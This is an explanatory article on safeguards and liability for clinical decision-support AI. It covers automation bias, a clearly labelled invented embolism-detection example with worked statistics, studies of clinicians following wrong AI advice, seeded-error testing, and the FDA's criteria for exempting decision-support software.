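# Safeguards and liability for clinical decision-support AI: automation bias, locked models, clinician review and incident reporting

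## What clinical decision-support AI does and how its errors become misdiagnoses

Clinical decision-support AI is software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment but leaves the decision to them. Early programs of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, applied hand-written rules to imitate an expert's reasoning. Current tools instead learn from labelled scans, patient records or very large bodies of text. They are often right, and clinicians usually do better with them. But they are sometimes wrong, and a clinician who follows wrong advice can misdiagnose a patient. It is legally unclear who is liable when that happens.

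### The tools and the people around them

AI image readers search a scan or photograph for a particular finding and mark where it seems to be. They dominate the market. By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,039 AI tools for radiology, nearly 80% of all the AI devices it had authorised, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

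Risk scores use data from the patient's record. A sepsis score combines temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results into one number that estimates the chance that an infection is becoming life-threatening. An alert appears on the ward's screens when the number crosses a threshold. Most US hospitals now run predictive models inside their electronic record systems.

Language-model assistants take a question or a case description in ordinary language and reply in prose. They can summarise medical knowledge, suggest treatments and draft a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older decision support, which displayed a recommendation or an alert. With an assistant, the clinician decides what to ask, and the wording of the question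 affects the answer. The 12 clinicians in the study worked through complex written cases and used the assistants mainly to look things up and for confirmation. They scanned the output, picked out one confirming cue and moved on. Clinicians working this way would be unlikely to question a wrong answer that matched their first guess.

In 2026, 81% of US physicians used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's (AMA) yearly survey, presented in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Much of that use is not directly for diagnosis. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 39% use it for summaries of research and standards of care, and 17% for help with a diagnosis.

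Each piece of advice involves several parties. The developer trains the model and sets the threshold at which it raises an alert. The regulator decides whether the developer may sell it, and for what use. The hospital buys the tool, connects it to its scanners and records, and chooses who sees the output. The clinician weighs that output and signs the diagnosis. Liability insurers cover the developer, the hospital and the clinician, and pay many of the claims. The patient bears any harm, often without knowing that software was involved.

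Each of these parties can reasonably believe that somebody else is doing the checking. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for unclear responsibility across the design, purchase, validation, monitoring and correction of clinical AI. Such a vacuum can exist even where the law applies. Agyei separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. This distinction is useful because a hospital can comply with every rule its regulator sets and still have nobody responsible for noticing that a tool has started missing things.

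### An invented embolism tool

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. When doctors suspect one, they order a CT scan with a contrast dye that makes blood vessels appear white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps where a clot blocks the flow. More than 30% of patients die without treatment and fewer than 10% die with it, according to figures cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a study of 117,063 such scans in one US health system.

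In this invented example, a hospital performs 10,000 of these scans a year, of which 1,000 show an embolism. It installs software (the "embolism tool") that flags suspected emboli. The tool flags 900 of the 1,000 emboli and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 scans without an embolism and correctly leaves the other 8,550 unflagged.

Four standard measures describe that performance:

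- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged: 8,550 of 9,000, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 900 of 1,350, or about 67%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of silences that are right: 8,550 of 8,650, or about 98.8%.

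Developers tend to advertise sensitivity and specificity, but radiologists need the predictive values because they know only whether the tool has flagged a clot, not whether the patient has one. In the hypothetical hospital, one flag in three is false despite 95% specificity, because scans without emboli outnumber scans with them nine to one.

Predictive values therefore depend on how common the condition is. If the embolism tool were used at a hospital where only 5% of scans show a clot, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 10,000 scans would yield 450 true flags and 475 false ones, so more than half the flags would be wrong. Ridley, in *AI can augment radiologists for detecting PE on CTPA scans*, describes commercial software with 92.6% sensitivity and 95.8% specificity, close to the invented figures. Its positive predictive value was higher, at 80.4%, mainly because 15.8% of the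 patients had an embolism.

The invented numbers are also realistic in other respects. *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in CTPA-based pulmonary embolism detection* (2025) reports sensitivity of 75–97% and specificity of 90–99.9% in recent large validation studies. The radiologists in the Goldsmith-Pinkham study diagnosed an embolism in about 10% of scans.

### From a wrong output to a wrong diagnosis

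Suppose a woman of 54 comes to the invented hospital's emergency department short of breath, with a clot in a small outer branch of her lung arteries. The emergency doctor suspects an embolism and orders the scan. The embolism tool processes the images but does not flag them. Small branches are a known weak point. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that detection fell in the smaller, more distal arteries.

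On the real platform that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, a scan with a suspected clot moves to the top of the radiologist's queue and triggers a bright orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. A scan without a suspected clot keeps its place and carries a grey indicator. The output has only these two values, so a scan that fell just short of the threshold gets the same grey indicator as one that was nowhere near it.

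Suppose the embolism tool has the same display. The radiologist opens the woman's scan with the grey indicator in view and more scans waiting. She has a fair chance of finding the clot if she searches the outer branches as carefully as she would without the tool, and a lower chance if the indicator leads her to shorten her search. In this case, she misses the clot and signs a report that excludes an embolism. The emergency doctor reads the report, diagnoses a chest infection and sends the patient home with antibiotics but without the blood-thinning drug she needs.

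By this point the original error is hard to recognise. The software's false negative has led to a negative report from the radiologist, and that report has led the emergency doctor to diagnose an infection. The emergency doctor may never have seen the software's output. Unless the hospital has kept that output and the version of the software that produced it, nobody can later establish what was on the radiologist's screen.

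A missing alert may also mean that the software never ran. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) reports that a commercial tool, which looks for clots on scans ordered for other reasons, did not analyse 21.3% of eligible scans after one hospital introduced it. A radiologist who took the lack of an alert on one of those scans as reassurance would have relied on a check that had not been done.

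False alarms can also harm patients by leading to the wrong treatment. For example, the tool marks a streak in the contrast dye as a clot, the radiologist accepts the mark, and the patient starts on blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. The real cause of the patient's breathlessness goes untreated because everyone believes they have found it.

### Automation bias

In both stories the clinician had the means to catch the error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice, or the absence of a warning, without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the concept from aviation research to later studies of clinical decision support. In a 1998 study of pilots on simulated flights in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement"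 for vigilant searching, meaning that the pilot relies on the cue instead of checking the instruments.

The same research named two types of error. An omission error is missing a finding because the AI did not flag it, as the radiologist did with the woman's clot. A commission error is acting on a wrong AI finding or recommendation, as with the streak of dye.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that isolated the omission error. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events needing a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared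 with 0.18 for students without it. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

Students at a joystick are not radiologists, and the size of the effect may not carry over. The pattern does seem to. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors while wrong or missing ones raised them. The invented embolism tool has the same shape:

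| Invented hospital, one year | Emboli | Clinicians find without the tool | Clinicians find with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the clot | 900 | 780 | 880 |
| Tool misses the clot | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 930 |

The tool brings a net gain of 80 diagnoses a year, which is a strong reason to use it. Its alerts lead clinicians to diagnose clots in 100 patients they would otherwise have missed, but they also miss 20 patients they would have diagnosed without the tool, and these are the omission errors. (Of the 100 clots the tool misses, clinicians would have missed another 30 anyway.) A hospital that looks only at the net gain will consider the tool an unqualified success. Courts, however, judge individual cases, which are much more likely to involve one of the 20 patients with a missed diagnosis than one of the 100 helped by an alert.

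Omission errors are also hard to see in routine data. The radiologists in the Goldsmith-Pinkham study agreed with the tool on 97% of scans when it detected no clot, and on 84% when it flagged one. Most scans contain no clot, so even a perfect reader would nearly always agree when the tool detects none, and the higher figure does not by itself show deference. In the invented hospital, the tool detects no clot on 8,650 scans. A perfect reader would overrule it on 100 of them, an agreement rate of 98.8%. The actual readers correctly overrule it on 50, which gives 99.4% (leaving aside any clots they report by mistake). The 50 emboli they miss therefore raise the agreement rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

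The problem may be worst here. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Language-model assistants may add another difficulty, since their fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this concern as plausible, but the studies it reviewed had not tested it directly.

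### Three safeguards and the liability behind them

Hospitals can use several safeguards to keep wrong outputs from harming patients. Locking prevents the model from changing during use, so the version in use is the one that was tested. Clinician review, also called keeping a clinician in the loop, requires a clinician to examine the AI's output before it affects care. Incident reporting collects events in which a tool contributed, or may have contributed, to patient harm or a risk of it. These include near misses, which someone caught before they harmed the patient.

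All of these safeguards depend on people who have to consider their own legal liability. In the AMA survey, physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI tools. When a developer offers an update to a locked model, the hospital can either run software it has not tested on its own patients or keep any faults the update would have fixed. If neither side knows who would be liable for the consequences of each choice, each has a reason to leave the testing and the decision to the other.

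Clinician review may become a weaker check over time. In the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or stopped checking them. The researchers add that institutional incentives to avoid missed diagnoses and potential liability may also have pushed radiologists towards agreement. A radiologist who overrules a flag and turns out to be wrong leaves a record of having ignored a warning, and if radiologists accept flags because of that worry, their review is no longer an independent check on the tool.

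Holding clinicians responsible may not make them check more. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in an experiment, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But this link emerged only in a later analysis of the results, and it may be that careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable.

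Incident reporting suffers most directly, because a report can look like an admission of fault. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, put the risks of AI in diagnosis at the top of its list of safety concerns for 2026. Pennic (2026) notes in *ECRI Releases 2026 Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns* that the list also includes a "culture of blame" that discourages health workers from reporting safety concerns and near misses. A radiologist who suspects that the grey indicator misled her, and who does not know whether the law will hold her, the hospital or the developer responsible for the miss, has good reason to keep quiet. Waiting for a lawsuit to bring out the facts is a poor substitute for reporting, because people can misremember what they saw. When pilots in the 1998 study described their decisions afterwards, they were prone to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had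 never been there.

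## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice

Incident reports and lawsuits include only errors that somebody noticed. To measure the rest, researchers give clinicians cases with a known answer, make some of the AI's advice wrong and count how often the clinicians follow the wrong advice. Published rates range from about 7% to 80%. Much of the variation arises because researchers counted different things, so a hospital that wants a rate for its own tool needs to choose its measure carefully and will probably have to run its own test.

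### A trial with deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to phrase requests to them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of fictitious patients, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 of the doctors, while for the other 22 the researchers had inserted deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

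The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for naming three possible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against them, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

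These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations because the second group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If the whole difference arose in the other three, it was about 28 points on those cases. It was probably larger still among doctors who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

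The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the 20 hours of training may have helped somewhat, but they did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same team, tested warning cues as a remedy and reported a gain of 7.6 points.

### Wrong advice from a machine, or from anyone

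Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A colleague's plausible but mistaken opinion may mislead a doctor too. The trial can't show whether a machine's mistake does more damage, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and the only difference was whether it contained errors.

A further control group could be given the same flawed recommendations, word for word, presented as an experienced colleague's opinion, which would separate the two explanations. If this group did as badly as the doctors who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, the wrong information would be enough to explain the errors. If it did better, the difference would measure how much doctors defer to the machine. Another group, given no advice, would show how many doctors would have made the same mistakes anyway.

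*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors reading chest X-rays respond differently to advice from an AI system than to advice from a colleague. The study recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and others as coming from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice sharply reduced accuracy among both the radiologists and the other doctors, and the label made no significant difference to accuracy. The radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but were still less accurate when it was wrong.

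That result favours the objection, but it is limited because Gaube and colleagues varied only the label. They did not test whether a language model's prose is more persuasive than a colleague's, or whether seeing the advice first makes a difference. Doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague about it, but software can show its answer before they have looked. Doctors also consult colleagues only occasionally, whereas a tool gives advice on every scan and can repeat the same kind of mistake each time.

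For a hospital, the lack of a group that received no advice matters more than the lack of a comparison with advice from a colleague. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a tool needs to know how many correct diagnoses it would lose by doing so. Whether clinicians would have followed the same wrong advice from a colleague matters less, because the patient is misdiagnosed either way.

### Experiments before ChatGPT

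Goddard and colleagues reviewed the medical evidence in 2012 and proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician starts with the right answer and changes it to match wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarizes findings that clinicians did this at rates of 6% to 11% across several specialties. The measure captures commission errors well, but it can miss omission errors if the clinician looks at the scan after seeing that the tool flagged nothing, because there is then no first answer to change.

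Early evidence of omission errors came from mammography. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect prompts from older detection software led readers to miss cancers they had identified without the software.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects on record. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and believed that a new AI product was suggesting the category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were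 82.3% and 45.5%. However, the suggestions did not come from a real AI, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of images.

Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, tested hospital clinicians from 13 US states on vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Their baseline accuracy was 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Three of the vignettes included predictions from a systematically biased model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that these predictions lowered accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. A systematic bias is a more realistic fault than a random error, because a model that has learned a false association will repeat it with every similar patient.

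### Practising clinicians and more realistic cases

More recent experiments are closer to ordinary work. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real patient cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with at least one CT or MRI image. Most of the radiologists received advice from GPT-4, including its uncorrected mistakes. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists' answer matched it in 25% to 31% of readings. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, the rate was 63% to 80%. GPT-4 got only five of the 20 cases wrong in the first format and seven in the second, so one or two persuasive errors could shift these rates considerably.

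Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of an AI's outputs without telling the radiologists who used it. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they made their own reading before seeing the AI's answer, they still switched to the wrong answer in 61 of 180.

Neither set of figures shows how many readers would have reached the same wrong answer without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to estimate this. Thirteen practising family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced a diagnosis for every consultation, but the doctors saw it in only 140. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first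 diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where they saw its diagnosis, after adjustment, and in 38.8% where they did not.

More than two thirds of the apparent deference may therefore have been coincidence, with the AI and the doctors misled by the same features of a case. The remaining 17 points are the best estimate of the AI's influence, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 36.8, so there may have been none. The assistant also clearly helped the doctors, whose top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. The company that makes the assistant is among the study's listed affiliations. *AISIM*, a 2025 study of radiologists and general practitioners, made the same kind of comparison and got a firmer result. When all three of an AI's leading suggestions were wrong, participants' odds of matching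 its answer were 3.8 times higher with the tool than without it.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with a working AI model. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, a participant who had originally been on the right side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. That 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the 36.1% from Pesapane's experiment.

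The invented embolism tool makes the difference plain. It misses 100 clots a year, of which clinicians find 70 without it and 50 with it. The same behaviour can appear as any of these figures:

| Measure (invented hospital) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misses that clinicians also miss | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Fall in the share of tool misses caught | 70% minus 50% | 20 points |
| Finds lost because of the tool, among all scans | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% |

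The 50% figure overstates the tool's effect because it includes 30 clots that clinicians would have missed anyway, and the 0.2% figure makes the problem look negligible. The fall of 20 points is the most useful figure for judging how the tool affects its users.

Clinicians also reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A hospital that trains its staff only to distrust AI could miss some of the 100 diagnoses that the embolism tool's correct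 flags add each year.

### Experience, time pressure, difficulty and the tool's record

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. Very experienced readers in the Dratsch experiment still lost almost 37 percentage points of accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants relied less on the AI if they had longer careers or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found that experts and self-confident users were less susceptible to wrong advice.

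Identifying which individuals are at risk is much harder. Gaube and colleagues called doctors susceptible if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time their advice was inaccurate. This applied to 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other doctors, while 28.3% of the radiologists got every such case right. But each doctor saw only two pieces of inaccurate advice, which is far too few to identify a careless reader. If every radiologist had had an even chance of catching each error, 25% would have missed both and 25% would have caught both, close to the actual results.

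Clinicians' stated trust is also a poor guide to whether they follow wrong advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. By contrast, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that 223 dermatologists classifying skin lesions relied mainly on their own judgement. The two studies involved tasks and professions too different to show why the results differ.

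The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants did not switch from right to wrong more often under the countdown, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth, and they relied more on the AI overall. Other experiments cited in their paper found that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some settings and reduced it in others. A ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure on a radiologist working through a full worklist at night.

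Wrong advice seems to do the most harm when checking it takes effort. The largest effects in the Gaube experiment included two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss abnormalities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a non-medical experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so required extra effort. The embolism tool tends to miss clots in small outer branches, which are also laborious to check for.

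Difficult cases are also where good advice helps most. In the Madrid study, the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 on the easiest. But the researchers defined difficulty by how the unaided doctors in the same study performed, so some cases will have counted as hard or easy by chance, which exaggerates the contrast.

Least is known about how a tool's usual accuracy affects whether clinicians follow its wrong advice. The advice was wrong in 25% of cases in the Gaube experiment, 30% in Pesapane's and 50% for Qazi's second group, but none of these teams varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same. The embolism tool is wrong on 5.5% of all scans, and on only 1.2% of those it doesn't flag. When mistakes are that rare, clinicians have good reason to trust the tool and little practice at catching its errors, so the experiments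 may understate how often they follow wrong advice. Seeing the occasional mistake may not help much. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The physicians received feedback showing that all the patients responded alike, but still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

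### How far vignettes predict behaviour on the ward

In a vignette, no patient is at risk, the researchers choose the information, and participants know their answers are being studied. Some of these conditions will make clinicians more careless than usual, and others will make them more careful. On a ward, a later blood test or a second doctor may also expose a mistake before it does harm.

Experiments that use curated images also miss how much an AI's accuracy can depend on who takes the images. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five people with ultrasound and then consulted an AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' decisions about biopsy did not improve.

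Evidence from real care is thin and mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In a 2026 trial in working clinics, physicians' notes were much the same whether or not the physicians had received a chatbot's assessment beforehand. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* treats this as evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the comparison covered all the notes, not just those where the chatbot had made a mistake, so it could miss cases where physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale but occasionally accepted an error.

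Vignettes are good evidence that wrong advice misleads competent clinicians, and they are a fair way to compare two versions of a display. But they are a poor way to estimate how often clinicians at a particular hospital follow wrong advice, because that depends on the hospital's tool, staff and cases.

### A seeded-error test

A hospital can measure its own rate with a seeded-error test, in which clinicians read cases that include known mistakes by the tool. The test should include the clinicians who will use the tool in practice, including trainees and night staff, and they should work at their normal workstations. Results from enthusiastic volunteers alone would be a poor guide to how often other clinicians follow wrong advice.

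The test works best with errors that the tool actually makes. The invented hospital can find missed clots by running the embolism tool over last year's scans and comparing its results with the radiologists' reports. An artificial error, such as a grey "no clot" indicator on a scan with a huge central clot, would fool almost nobody and make the staff look safer than they are. The reports omit any clot that the original radiologist missed, so senior radiologists should reread a sample of the scans reported as clear, using the patients' later records. The test set also needs false flags, to detect commission errors (here, accepting a clot that isn't there), and plenty of scans on which the tool is right.

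A practical test has to differ from ordinary use in some way. In ordinary use, the embolism tool misses a clot on one scan in 100, so a radiologist would have to read 2,000 scans to see 20 misses. If the hospital raises the miss rate to one in ten for the test, 200 scans are enough, but radiologists may notice that the tool is doing badly and become more vigilant than usual.

The test should use only archived scans with the names removed, because falsifying the tool's output on a live scan could remove a flag and lead to a missed diagnosis. The scans should be on a separate worklist whose reports cannot enter patients' records. Rereading old scans may reveal a clot that the hospital missed, so the team needs an agreed way to alert the patient's doctor. An ethics committee should approve the plan. The radiologists in Pesapane's study did not know that some outputs were altered, but a hospital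 has to keep its staff's confidence after the test. It can tell them beforehand that some outputs will be wrong without saying which or how many. It should also promise not to use individual results for discipline, since a handful of cases is weak evidence about any one reader.

The hospital should mainly compare how radiologists read the same scans with the tool's output shown and hidden. Each radiologist reads half of the scans with the output and half without it, and the next radiologist does the reverse, so that every scan is read both ways but nobody reads it twice. The main result is the share of the tool's misses that readers catch in each condition. The hospital should also record accepted false flags, rejected correct flags and the treatment that each reader would recommend. It should record treatment separately because readers can categorise a case correctly but still follow the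 AI when deciding how to manage it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainees in breast imaging, found that trainees changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases that they had categorised correctly despite a wrong AI estimate.

Suppose the invented hospital wants to detect a fall from 70% to 50% in tool misses caught. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. The standard formula for the number of readings in each condition is:

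n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 comes from the chosen false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the chosen power. The middle bracket reflects how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the fall the study aims to detect. Only readings of scans with a missed clot count towards the 90.

The formula assumes that readings are independent, but readings by the same radiologist tend to be more alike than readings by different radiologists. The usual correction multiplies the number of readings by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of readings per person in each condition and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's readings are. With ten readings each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the study needs about 170 readings per condition instead of 90. Eighteen radiologists who each read 20 scans with missed clots, ten with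 the output shown and ten with it hidden, would supply 180 per condition.

This correction applies only when each person reads in a single condition. When everyone reads in both, differences in skill partly cancel out and the hospital may need fewer readings. But several people will be reading the same difficult scans, which tends to increase the number needed. A statistician can account for both effects with a model that includes reader and case, as Cusacovich and colleagues did.

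Their study was too small to reliably detect a difference of 17 points. It had 51 wrong-advice consultations with the AI visible and 47 with it hidden, but needed about 130 of each, even before any correction for repeated readings. A department with six radiologists will have the same problem and would do better to pool its test with other hospitals that use the same tool.

Even an adequate test gives only a rough estimate. If the invented hospital took 90 independent readings per condition and observed the expected fall of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from 6 to 34 points. If the tool missed clots in 100 patients a year, that range would mean 6 to 34 patients whose clots the radiologists would have found without the tool.

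## Working out which rules a tool falls under

A hospital's own test matters most when nobody else has tested the tool. Whether a regulator has examined it depends mainly on whether the law treats it as a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. The European Union has no equivalent exemption and is adding a second set of rules for AI. A product that no US regulator has examined may therefore need outside certification before a European hospital can use it.

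### The four US criteria

Congress created the US exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, gives the agency's current reading of it. The document is guidance and binds nobody, but it shows which software the agency means to regulate. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

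1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

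The criteria apply to the developer's intended purpose for each function, and one product can combine exempt and regulated functions. A hospital should therefore start by listing the product's functions.

The hypothetical embolism tool fails criterion 1 because it analyses CT scans. One failure is enough, so the hospital does not need to check the other criteria. Every other tool that analyses scans also fails criterion 1, which is one reason radiology tools make up so much of the FDA's list of authorised AI devices.

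Suppose the invented hospital also wants an assistant that takes a patient's diagnosis, age and laboratory results and displays the treatment options in current guidelines. The FDA lists this kind of matching as an example of exempt software, so the assistant should meet the first three criteria. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what it discloses. The FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and have the software alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data.

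Much software would not meet that standard. One FDA example is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device, even though the decision is not urgent and clinicians have time to study the evidence, because they cannot see which inputs it considered, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables drove the recommendation.

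Whether a sepsis alert meets criterion 1 depends on the data it uses. Occasional readings of temperature and blood pressure do not generally count as a pattern, but the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as one. The alert fails criteria 3 and 4 in either case, because it is an alarm for a life-threatening condition.

| Criterion | Embolism tool (invented) | Guideline-matching assistant | Sepsis alert |
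|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No image, signal or pattern | Fails: analyses CT scans | Meets | Meets with occasional readings, fails with hourly ones |
| 2. Medical information | Fails: works from an image | Meets | Meets with occasional readings, fails with hourly ones |
| 3. Supports the clinician's decision | Fails: points to a specific diagnosis | Meets if it offers options | Fails: raises an alarm for a specific condition |
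| 4. Independent review | Probably fails: a suspected embolism is urgent | Meets if it discloses enough | Fails: too little time for review |
| Result | Device | Exempt if it meets all four | Device |

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that these tools still fail criterion 3, so the agency can resume enforcement. The law firm Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate.

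The FDA also dropped its 2022 statement that a risk score for a specific disease fails criterion 3. As an example of a score it will not regulate, it now gives one that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A score that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is still a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said where the boundary between the two lies.

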